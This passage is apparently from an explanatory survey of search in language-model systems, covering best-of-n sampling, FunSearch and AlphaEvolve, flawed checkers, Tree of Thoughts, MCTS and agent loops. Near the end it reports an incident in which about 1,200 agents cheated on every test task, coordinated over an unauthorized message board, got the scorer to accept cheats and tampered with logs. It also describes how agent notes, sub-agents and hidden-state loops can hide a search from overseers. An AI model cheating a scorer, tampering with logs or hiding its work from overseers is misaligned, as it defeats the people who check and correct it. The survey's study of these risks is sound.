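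Once the paragraphs about the first move were back in place, restoring deeper ones made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model writes out deep lookahead but doesn't act on it. However, the deeper paragraphs could have shaped the shallow ones and then become unnecessary. A paragraph such as "so this move looks strong" counts as shallow because it mentions only the model's own move, even if the model wrote it after working through several replies. Ruling out this explanation would require removing the deep paragraphs and having the model rewrite everything that came after them.

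Ignoring deep lookahead may also be sensible. If a model often loses track of the board after three or four imagined moves, its conclusions about those positions are unreliable, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to give them little weight. If so, models that track the board better might also make more use of their deeper search. Most of the 14 entrants were open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, and not all were reasoning models. None was among the leading models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which solves most chess puzzles without writing out any reasoning.

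## Generate-and-test loops with an outside checker

A program outside the model can also choose among candidates. In the simplest case, the program asks the model for several complete answers to the same problem, scores each one and keeps the best. The attempts are independent, so the model cannot use one failed attempt to improve the next, as it can when it retries within one trace.

### The chance that at least one try succeeds

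Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.02, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. With a hundred attempts it is about 87%, and reaching 95% takes 149.

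In a generate-and-test loop, ordinary code does the optimizing by selecting among the model's attempts. The model doesn't have to look ahead or compare attempts, and its input need not show that it is making a hundred of them. Even a random digit generator would open a two-digit combination lock 63% of the time in 100 tries, because the lock checks each guess.

The model raises *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Random digits would practically never open a twenty-digit lock, however long the loop ran. A model that has learned which answers are plausible can raise *p* from practically zero to 2%, which makes the loop likely to find a correct answer after enough attempts.

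### How far selection moves the output

When the scores are numbers instead of pass or fail, the usual method is best-of-*n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* samples. A standard formula gives the distance between the outputs of this loop and those of the model alone:

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how many times more likely the loop makes each output than a single sample from the model does, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs the loop produces. The formula can be derived using *u*, the fraction of the model's outputs that score below a given one. For a single sample, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* samples, *u* has density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and the average logarithm of that density is the formula above.

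For *n* = 100, this gives 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits. Once *n* is large, each additional bit of selection requires about twice as many samples.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which many papers treated as the exact KL divergence between best-of-*n* and the original model, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, best-of-*n* can at most make the better one certain, a divergence of one bit, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is close to exact when the model's outputs are so varied that the same one rarely appears twice among the *n* samples.

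The KL divergence measures how much the loop changes the model's behaviour, and a small value implies that the model's abilities are largely intact. It doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement, which depends on the scorer. The analysis by Beirami and colleagues also implies that best-of-*n* makes no output more than *n* times as likely as before. If a model produces some answer once in a million samples, best-of-100 will return it at most once in 10,000 runs.

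### Repeated sampling in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how much repeated sampling alone could improve models' results. They drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves (the same quantity as pass@*k*). On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

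Repeated sampling could produce large gains even for weak models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models solved none of these problems with any number of samples, so repetition didn't help models whose chance of success on each sample, *p*, was practically zero.

The 56% counts a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. A developer with a new bug may have no such tests and would need another way to find the right attempt. Brown and colleagues found that choosing among attempts without such a check can fail badly. On a set of mathematics problems, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the success rate of the best automatic way of picking an answer, by majority vote or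 with a learned scorer, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The formula for *k* tries also overstates coverage if *p* is an average over many problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed these samples and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard, but actual coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, since different models tend to fail on the same problems.

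### Loops that build on their best candidates

A loop can also keep its best candidates and show them to the model in the next round. Small improvements then add up, as they do when a model retries with useful comments on its mistakes. This works only if the score rises with each improvement, because the loop keeps the candidates with the highest scores.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a generate-and-test loop with an outside checker. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to search for the largest possible cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with *n* coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Fixed code builds the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that keeps it valid. The language model writes only the short function that assigns the priorities.

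Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. A database picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short code.
2. The prompt lists the weaker version as "priority_v0" and the stronger as "priority_v1", followed by the first line of an empty "priority_v2".
3. The model fills in the new version.
4. An evaluator runs the code and scores it by the size of the set it builds. The loop discards programs that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set, and stores the others.

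The database divides the programs into separate populations called islands. Every four hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each one with a top program from a surviving island. Without this, the search could get stuck on variations of one mediocre idea.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, though only four of 140 runs found one that size. It also raised the lower bound, from 2.2180 to 2.2202, on how fast cap sets can grow with the number of dimensions. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so the true growth rate is still far from settled. On a more practical problem, packing items into bins as they arrive, FunSearch found a rule that used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum in simulations with 100,000 items, compared with 3.79% more for the standard "best fit" rule.

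These results took around a million samples from a fairly fast model with no extra training on the problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that the model used little context about the problem and that its suggestions were only marginal improvements. Each prompt contained just two earlier programs, so each forward pass had access to only a small part of the search. The database stored the candidates, the evaluator compared them, and the sampling rule determined which to develop.

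*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor to FunSearch that uses stronger models and edits whole files of code instead of single functions. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most and improved on it in several cases.

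For most of these problems, the programs in the population were themselves search programs. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score was the quality of what it found. One slow call to the model could thus start a search through millions of candidates using little compute. The system contains two searches, one over programs and one that each program runs, and both take place outside the forward pass.

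In other experiments, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a single program that would work for every size of a problem. One such program constructs small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite three-dimensional space, and its construction slightly improved on the best one known. Another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof that the program was correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

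A weaker model can sometimes do the same job as a stronger one with more tries. On one problem about how strongly a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in some calls to a cheap model occasionally worked better than using expensive models alone, perhaps because the candidates were more varied.

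People also steer these searches. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve found much better constructions after the researchers told it what size was possible. Georgiev and colleagues report that it always did much better with help from an expert on the problem, so the results don't measure what the loop can do alone.

Loops of this kind have since become easier to build and use. Google has made AlphaEvolve generally available on its cloud platform, according to Tamulevičius, one of its engineers. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a loop that fits in one Python script, makes one model call per round and keeps only the best program so far. The paper's title claims ten records for $28.

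In *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), the model writes three routines instead of a complete search program. They choose a starting point, improve a solution locally and disturb it at random. Ordinary code then alternates between disturbing and improving, so the search can escape from solutions that no small change can improve. This loop found new best packings of 11, 12, 15 and 16 hexagons inside a larger hexagon, and of 14, 17 and 23 after experts adjusted the code slightly. In all these systems, the model only proposes candidates inside a fixed loop that people designed, which is how *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve and its relatives.

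### When the checker accepts wrong answers

The success formula assumes that the loop recognizes a correct answer when it has one. Iyengar gives a version for checkers that make mistakes. Suppose the checker accepts a correct answer with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*, and the loop submits a random accepted answer. Each attempt then has a chance *a* = *tp* of being correct and accepted, and a chance *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of being accepted at all. After *k* tries, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

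(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

The second factor approaches 1 as *k* grows, but the first, the share of accepted answers that are correct, doesn't change. The product therefore can't exceed that share, regardless of the number of tries. The table uses the earlier example of *p* = 0.02, with a checker that accepts every correct answer and either none or 5% of the wrong ones.

| Tries | Correct answer, perfect checker | Correct answer, 5% false acceptance | Wrong answer, 5% false acceptance |
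|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 36% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 71% |

When there are 49 wrong attempts for every correct one, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong attempts can produce a set of accepted answers that is at most 29% correct. Lowering that error rate to 1% would raise the limit to 67%.

In this example, the share of submitted answers that are wrong is the same however many tries the loop makes. Over a collection of problems, that share rises with more tries. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled solutions to short programming tasks until one passed the standard tests, then checked it with a much larger set of tests. The easy tasks got a correct solution within a few tries. The tasks that needed many tries were mostly hard ones, on which a passing solution was more likely to be wrong. One task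 was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm done by wrong solutions. If a hidden bug does four times as much harm as a correct solution does good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computation. When bugs are harmful enough, the best number of tries is zero. The right limit depends heavily on the tests and on how harmful a bug is, so the existence of a limit matters more than the specific number.

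They also found that some weak models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o with any number of tries, because too many of the answers that passed the tests were wrong. This can be true even though Iyengar found that wrong answers from stronger models pass the tests more often, from 1.5% of the time for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, because weak models produce so many more wrong answers to begin with. At those rates, if the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 3% of the strong model's passing answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

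A checker that rejects correct answers does less harm if the loop can try again. On a set of software bugs, a model-based checker lowered a coding agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% because the agent had no second attempt after the checker rejected a correct fix.

### Candidates that exploit the scorer

A search for high scores will also find outputs that score high by mistake. Suppose one output in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scorer and gets the top score. By the formula for at least one success, best-of-10 returns an exploit about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one about 63% of the time. This can happen without the model intending the exploit or noticing the flaw. Stroebl and colleagues cite 2022 work by Gao and colleagues on the same danger, where optimizing too hard against a learned scorer lowers the true quality of the output.

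As *n* grows, the success rate of best-of-*n* comes to depend only on how often the highest-scoring answers are right. Iyengar compared a combined score from many learned scorers with the verdicts of language-model judges. On mathematics problems, the answer with the highest score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, which was worse than asking a single judge once. A scorer that works well in one subject can therefore lead a search to wrong answers in another.

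Exploiting the scorer is a greater risk in evolutionary loops than in independent sampling, because a candidate that does so goes back into the prompts and the model writes variations on it. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes in several set-ups. For example, some problems require a function that is never negative, but a program can check only finitely many points, so a candidate can score well by dipping below zero between them. Scorers that relied on cheap language models were also exploitable.

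A score that gives credit for partial progress can work better than a stricter one. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, the obvious score is the number of touching cylinders, but Georgiev and colleagues got better results with a score based on the distances between them. FunSearch also needs a score that gives partial credit, and its developers excluded theorem proving from its scope because a nearly correct proof has no obvious score. Partial credit makes the search easier, but the score then measures the real goal less directly, so someone still has to check the final result against the original problem.

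### Models as checkers and the case for sound verifiers

Most tasks have no test suite or proof checker, and the obvious substitute is to have a language model judge the answers. A model's judgement of its own work is especially doubtful, since the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. In the cryptarithm experiments described earlier, the model often did the arithmetic correctly and then misjudged whether a candidate fitted.

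Using other models as judges does not remove the problem. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts rather than one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, with almost no effect on the final results. On GPQA, the judges' errors were less uniform, and using nine verdicts improved results by up to 4.8 percentage points. Repeated checking therefore helps only to the extent that the checks make mistakes on different answers.

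Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the experiment with shuffled maze records, argues that language models should propose solutions and that sound verifiers outside the model should decide which to accept. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so in the formula above *f* is zero and the ceiling *a*/*s* is 100%, as long as the model is sometimes right and the verifier accepts some correct answers. A weaker model makes the search take longer but doesn't make the accepted answers less reliable. Proof checkers and programs that check a plan step by step against a puzzle's rules come close to this ideal.

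The argument is strong where such a verifier exists, but a verifier can only check against what someone has written down. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one the user meant, and a plan can satisfy every stated rule and still do damage that no rule mentions. This objection gets stronger as *k* grows, because a longer search is more likely to reach cases the rules left out.

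## Tree-search scaffolds and agent loops

A generate-and-test loop scores only complete answers, so it uses as much compute on an attempt that goes wrong in its first line as on one that nearly succeeds. A tree-search scaffold also scores partial answers, so it can drop a bad start early and use the remaining model calls on better ones. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu et al., 2023) introduced the best-known design.

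### Tree of Thoughts

The method splits a task into steps, or "thoughts". A step should be small enough for the model to suggest several different versions, and large enough for it to judge whether a version helps. A single token is usually too small to judge, and a whole book is too large to write coherently in one go. The scaffold then repeats three operations:

1. It asks the model for possible next steps from each partial solution it has kept.
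2. It asks the model how promising each extended solution is.
3. It uses the ratings to decide which partial solutions to extend next.

In a breadth-first search, the code adds one step to every partial solution it has kept, then keeps only the best *b* results. In a depth-first search, it extends the most promising partial solution until it is complete or gets too low a rating. The code then goes back one step and tries the next option.

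For long steps, such as paragraphs, the scaffold gives the model the same prompt several times, relying on random sampling to vary the replies. For short steps, it asks for a list in a single reply, because separate replies would often repeat one another. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), sampled branches still often converge on similar content, so a large tree may contain little variety. The model can rate each partial solution separately or vote for the best of several.

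Yao and colleagues' main example is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number once. One step combines two numbers and leaves one fewer. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose these first steps:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
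| 9 × 10 = 90 | 4, 13, 90 | No |

The model doesn't see the last column. It labels each set of remaining numbers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" after trying a few combinations and judging whether the numbers are far too big or too small. The scaffold collects three labels for each set and keeps the five best sets.

Starting from 4, 4 and 10, adding 4 + 4 = 8 leaves 8 and 10, which cannot make 24. Subtracting 10 − 4 = 6 instead leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. The full solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

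Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to ten revisions, with a signal when the answer is wrong | 27% |
| At least one correct answer in 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per level | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per level | 74% |

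About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first step, because the step was invalid or the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. After a first step such as 4 + 9, even correct arithmetic could not make 24. Keeping only the best-rated step at each level solved 45% of the puzzles, which accounts for more than half of the gain from Tree of Thoughts. The 49% for 100 chains depends on an outside check to pick out the correct answer, whereas Tree of Thoughts used the model's ratings to choose its answer.

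The search took about 5,500 forward passes per puzzle, one for each token generated, compared with 6,700 for the 100 chains. VentureBeat's *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast, accurate and inexpensive* reports about 100,000 model calls for a full set of 1,362 puzzles, or about 73 per puzzle. Only about 11 of these can be requests for new steps (one at the first level and five at each of the next two), so most of the calls are for rating.

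The proposals matter more than the ratings. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the method solved 19% of the puzzles. Switching only the ratings to GPT-4 raised this to 31%, while switching only the proposals raised it to 64%.

The second task was to write four paragraphs that end in four given, unrelated sentences. The model wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. In a blind comparison, some of the researchers judged the tree-search passage more coherent than the chain-of-thought passage in 41 of 100 cases and less coherent in 21. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the tree-search passages an average of 7.56 out of 10. But it gave an average of 7.67 to passages that the model had written directly and then revised up to five times, so tree search wasn't clearly necessary for this task.

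Tree of Thoughts used depth-first search for the third task, filling in 5 × 5 crosswords. It got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles, while chain of thought got 15.6% of the words right and solved about 1% of the puzzles. Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell to 20%. The code abandoned a branch when the model judged that a remaining clue was impossible to fill, but this judgement was sometimes wrong. For example, GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete word in one solution, for a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues switched off this pruning, the share of correct words fell to 41.5%, but the search came across three complete solutions that it had missed with pruning.

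### Which parts of the search are in the model

Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes these scaffolds in the vocabulary of older search programs, which have states, a way to generate successors, and a heuristic that estimates how close a state is to the goal. For the Game of 24, the parts divide as follows:

| Part of the search | Where it happens |
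|---|---|
| Proposing next steps | Model |
| Rating a set of remaining numbers | Model |
| Storing the tree | Code |
| Comparing ratings and discarding candidates | Code |
| Deciding when to stop | Code |

The division resembles the one in the Go and chess programs that combined a hard-coded tree search with learned judgement. A call that rates 4, 4 and 10 receives only those three numbers, with no indication that other candidates exist. A line of code later compares its label with theirs. The model may do a small search within the call by trying a few combinations before it chooses a label, but the tree, including its discarded branches, exists only in the program's memory.

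The designer can choose which parts of the search happen in the scaffold and which happen in the model's text. For example, when the model votes among five plans, a single call receives all five and compares them, so the selection happens in the model's text.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts never revises its rating of a state, even if everything that follows from that state fails. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) follows branches to their ends and uses the results to correct its earlier estimates. Two scaffolds apply MCTS to language models. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced RAP (Reasoning via Planning), designed for problems that a model can simulate in text. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan et al., 2023) introduced LATS, which lets the model act in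 an outside environment, such as a website.

Each round begins with **selection**. Starting at the root of the tree, the code moves at each level to the child with the highest value of

*V* + *w* × √(ln *N*<sub>parent</sub> / *N*<sub>child</sub>).

*V* is the child's average result so far, and the *N*s are the numbers of times the search has visited the parent and the child. The second term is large for children that the search has rarely tried, and the weight *w* scales it. Suppose the search has visited a parent ten times. Child A has seven visits and an average of 0.6, and child B has three visits and an average of 0.4. With *w* = 1, A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.28, so the search tries B next even though its average is lower.

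In the **expansion** step, the model proposes several actions from the selected state. The scaffolds differ in how they determine each action's result. RAP prompts the same model separately to predict the resulting state, while LATS carries out the action and records what the environment returns.

To evaluate a step, RAP can combine several signals, such as the probability the model gave to the action and the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the step is correct. LATS takes a weighted average of the model's own score and the share of samples that proposed the same action. Both scaffolds then follow one continuation to its end, picking a highly rated action at each step.

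The last step is **backup**, which passes the result to every state on the path. LATS averages it with the earlier results. If the new attempt through B fails and scores 0, B's average drops from 0.4 to 0.3. In the next round A scores 1.19 and B 1.07, so the search returns to A. After each failure, LATS also has the model write a comment on what went wrong, and the scaffold includes these comments in later prompts.

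Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange blocks into given stacks. The columns show the minimum number of moves a problem requires:

| Model and method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten plans correct | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |
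| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |

With RAP's search, LLaMA-33B did as well as GPT-4 or better, despite being a much weaker model. In one example, LLaMA-33B first put the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but blocked the other. Chain of thought could not undo this mistake, while RAP made the same mistake in its early rounds and then explored other moves. Some of the improvement came from ordinary code that listed the legal moves in each state and rewarded states that met more of the goal conditions. The model did not have this code when it wrote a plan directly.

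The results for LATS on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, need a similar caveat. GPT-3.5 answered 32% correctly in a single attempt when it could look things up, and 63% with LATS. But the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, so the 63% measures how well the search uses feedback more than how well it would answer a new question. When Zhou and colleagues replaced MCTS with depth-first search, accuracy fell to 42%, and without the model's scores it fell to 37%. The caveat applies less to HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, where LATS raised GPT-3.5 from 57% to 84%, because the search used tests that a model had written and the real tests were run only at the end.

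A successful LATS search on HotPotQA used about 173,000 tokens on average. LATS must also be able to return to earlier states. This is easy with text, because the scaffold can copy an earlier transcript into a new prompt, but it can't take back an e-mail it has already sent.

### Thought of Search

*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) argues that planning methods of this kind are inefficient and give up both soundness and completeness. A sound search returns only correct solutions, and a complete one finds a solution whenever there is one. Tree of Thoughts is not sound, because the model can write a false equation and rate the result "sure". It isn't complete either, because it may discard the only solvable candidate if that candidate ranks sixth on its level or contains a word like "agend".

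An alternative is to ask the model to write two short functions. The successor function takes a state and returns every state that is one legal step away. In the Game of 24, it takes a list of numbers and returns every list that can be made by replacing two of them with the result of one arithmetic operation. The goal test checks whether a state is a solution, which in this game means that the list contains only 24. Ordinary breadth-first or depth-first search can then use these functions to solve any puzzle of that type without calling the model again.

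Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives up to six results because subtraction and division can go either way, so there are up to 36 first steps. Each of these leaves at most 18 second steps, and each of those leaves up to six third steps. A program can check all 3,888 sequences in a fraction of a second. Katz and colleagues report 100% accuracy on four kinds of problem after a few calls to a model.

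Writing correct functions took some back-and-forth with a human expert. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replaced the expert's feedback with unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. One checks that the goal test rejects the list 24, 1, where a number is left over. Another catches a successor function that turns 1, 1, 4, 6 into 6, 5, which takes two steps at once. A third checks for missing successors, such as those with fractions, which some puzzles need. For example, 24 can be made from 3, 3, 8 and 8 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

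When a check fails, the scaffold prompts the model with the failed example to produce a new version. The method reached 100% accuracy on all five kinds of problem, including Sokoban and the small crosswords, with a limit of 19 calls for each kind. VentureBeat reports an average of 2.2 calls for the Game of 24, after which breadth-first search solved all 1,362 puzzles in under two seconds.

The model's text describes the rules of the game. After the model has finished, a different program searches through the puzzles, which the model may never have received. The search is therefore in neither the model's forward passes nor the tokens it wrote.

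The method's soundness depends on the two functions. Cao and colleagues note that passing the unit tests doesn't guarantee correct code, so they still check the solutions. The method also needs a problem whose legal steps and goals someone can state exactly. No short function can test whether four paragraphs form a coherent passage, and for such tasks the model's own ratings may be the best heuristic available. The critique is therefore strongest for puzzles with exact rules, but those are also the tasks with the largest reported gains from tree-search scaffolds.

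### Agents that act and read the result

Many useful tasks have no exact successor function because nobody knows in advance what an action will do, so an agent has to act to find out. In the basic loop, known as ReAct, the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a search query or a command. The scaffold carries out the action and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

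Suppose an agent has to find out why a program crashes. It changes a line, runs the tests, finds that three still fail, undoes the change and tries something else. This is a search in which the candidates are versions of the program and the test suite evaluates them. Unlike the code in Tree of Thoughts, the agent loop contains no search algorithm. The model decides when to backtrack, and backtracks by writing an ordinary command.

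A long task produces more text than the model can take in at once, so agents also keep notes outside the context window. An agent might write a ten-step plan to a file, work on the first three steps, and read the file again after the scaffold has removed the early part of the transcript. The forward passes that carry out step four then follow a plan whose reasons are no longer in the context. An agent can also divide the search among sub-agents, which are separate model runs with their own transcripts. It might give three sub-agents one possible cause of a crash each and receive a short report from each. The main transcript then contains the comparison of the reports but none of the failed attempts behind them. An overseer would need the files and all four transcripts to reconstruct the search.

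Tree-search scaffolds and agent loops add overhead that classical planning research often ignored. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists tokens, waiting time, tool calls and communication between agents, and argues that planning includes deciding how much to reason, search and check before acting.

Written lessons from failures do not always help. Zhou and colleagues tested agents in a simulated online shop, where they had to buy a product that fit a description. The agents often wrote generic comments on their failures and tended to get stuck. With 30 attempts at each purchase, GPT-3.5 succeeded 32% of the time without such comments, 35% with them and 38% with LATS, compared with 59.6% for human experts. There were only 50 tasks, so the gap between 32% and 38% is three purchases.

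The research organization METR measures the time horizons of models working in such loops. It defines these horizons the same way as those for answers without written reasoning, but the models can write freely and use tools. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Without written reasoning, the later GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. In May 2026, METR published an estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest horizon its tasks can measure.

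Differences between the two sets of tasks can't fully explain a ratio of around 60 to one, but it isn't known how much of it comes from search. An agent can also look up facts, use a program for calculations and read a file that wouldn't fit in a prompt. Many long tasks consist mostly of steps that are easy to choose but take time to carry out.

### A search spread over many agents

Agents can also share their notes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorized. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarizes it in a post of the same title. About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). Within four hours, they had found a way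 to cheat on every task in their test. They then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

The search targeted the same scorer that evaluated its results, which is a more deliberate version of the loophole-finding seen in evolutionary loops. The board could also serve the group as a transcript serves a single model. If one agent posts that a method has failed, the others can skip it, and if one posts a partial success, the others can build on it. No agent needs to hold the whole search in its context, so someone checking a single agent's transcript might find a few attempts and some messages but miss the larger effort. The messages were readable text, but the investigators still needed a total of six days at OpenAI to develop their account of what had happened.

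### Whether reasoning models still gain from a tree

When Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's score from 4% to 74%, chains of thought were short and rarely backtracked. Today's reasoning models propose, check and abandon ideas within a single trace, so an explicit tree has less to add. Even in 2023, the gain was small on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. Yao and colleagues found that a simple tree search raised its score from 86 to 90 on 100 elementary math problems from GSM8K, and from 82 to 83 on 100 common-sense questions.

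Trees also look worse once the comparison includes their cost. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024) gives these figures for LLaMA3-8B on GSM8K:

| Method | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 170 | 76.9% |
| Majority vote of 32 chains | 5,200 | 87.3% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 10,800 | 83.0% |
| RAP | 18,600 | 86.2% |
| The paper's own planning method | 12,400 | 92.6% |

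A simple vote beat both older tree searches with half the computation or less. The paper's own method did better than the vote, but it used more than twice as many tokens and a model with extra training, so the table doesn't show the effect of the search alone. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standard way of reporting computation to make such comparisons possible. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026) examines two newer tree searches and argues that a scaffold should adapt its search to the available budget and the size of the model, because a fixed policy either wastes computation or cuts the search short.

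A branch in Tree of Thoughts can't read what failed in the other branches, whereas a model that retries within one trace can read its earlier failures. However, separate branches can run at the same time, and a false conclusion in one doesn't carry over to the others. Whether these benefits outweigh the disadvantage probably depends on how good the ratings are. *STATe-of-Thoughts* cites work in which MCTS with a trained scorer for individual steps beat both best-of-*n* and Tree of Thoughts with the same amount of computation.

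It also cites a method that trains a model on the branches a tree search kept and discarded. The trained model then writes a single chain of thought, using the usual amount of compute, and performs about as well as the tree search. If this works widely, developers could use tree search mainly during training, and the finished system would need no search code.

None of these accuracy comparisons used a leading 2026 reasoning model, so it is uncertain how much such a model would still gain from tree search. A tree guided only by the model's own evaluation of its partial work probably adds little to a long trace. Tree search should help more where a reliable check can score partial results, as a test suite does for code. For puzzles like the Game of 24, a model that can run programs needs neither a tree scaffold nor a long trace, because it can write the two functions and the search loop itself.

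## Loops that pass hidden states instead of text

All the loops described so far leave a written record, such as a reasoning trace, a stored tree of branches or a message board. Some newer designs carry hidden states from one run of the layers to the next, either alongside the text or in place of it. A search in such a loop could extend over many runs and leave little or no written record.

### Feeding the hidden state back

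Ordinary decoding sends only the sampled token, which carries 17 bits, from the top layer back to the bottom. It then discards the hidden state that produced the token. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits, although a model could probably use only part of that. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a model therefore has to use tokens to describe its intermediate results or recompute them at each position.

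Coconut, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2024, skips tokens while the model reasons and uses the final hidden state directly as the next input embedding. Each reasoning step is a "continuous thought", a list of numbers that need not correspond to any word. The model returns to ordinary tokens for its answer. Because no sampling interrupts the chain, training can send the gradient back through all the thoughts. This makes each thought more useful to the next but does not push it to resemble language.

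Sheffield and colleagues describe two designs that stay closer to ordinary text. One feeds the model an average of many token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities it gave to the tokens, so it doesn't have to choose a single token before continuing. The other adds new tokens with no meaning in any human language, which the model learns to use during training.

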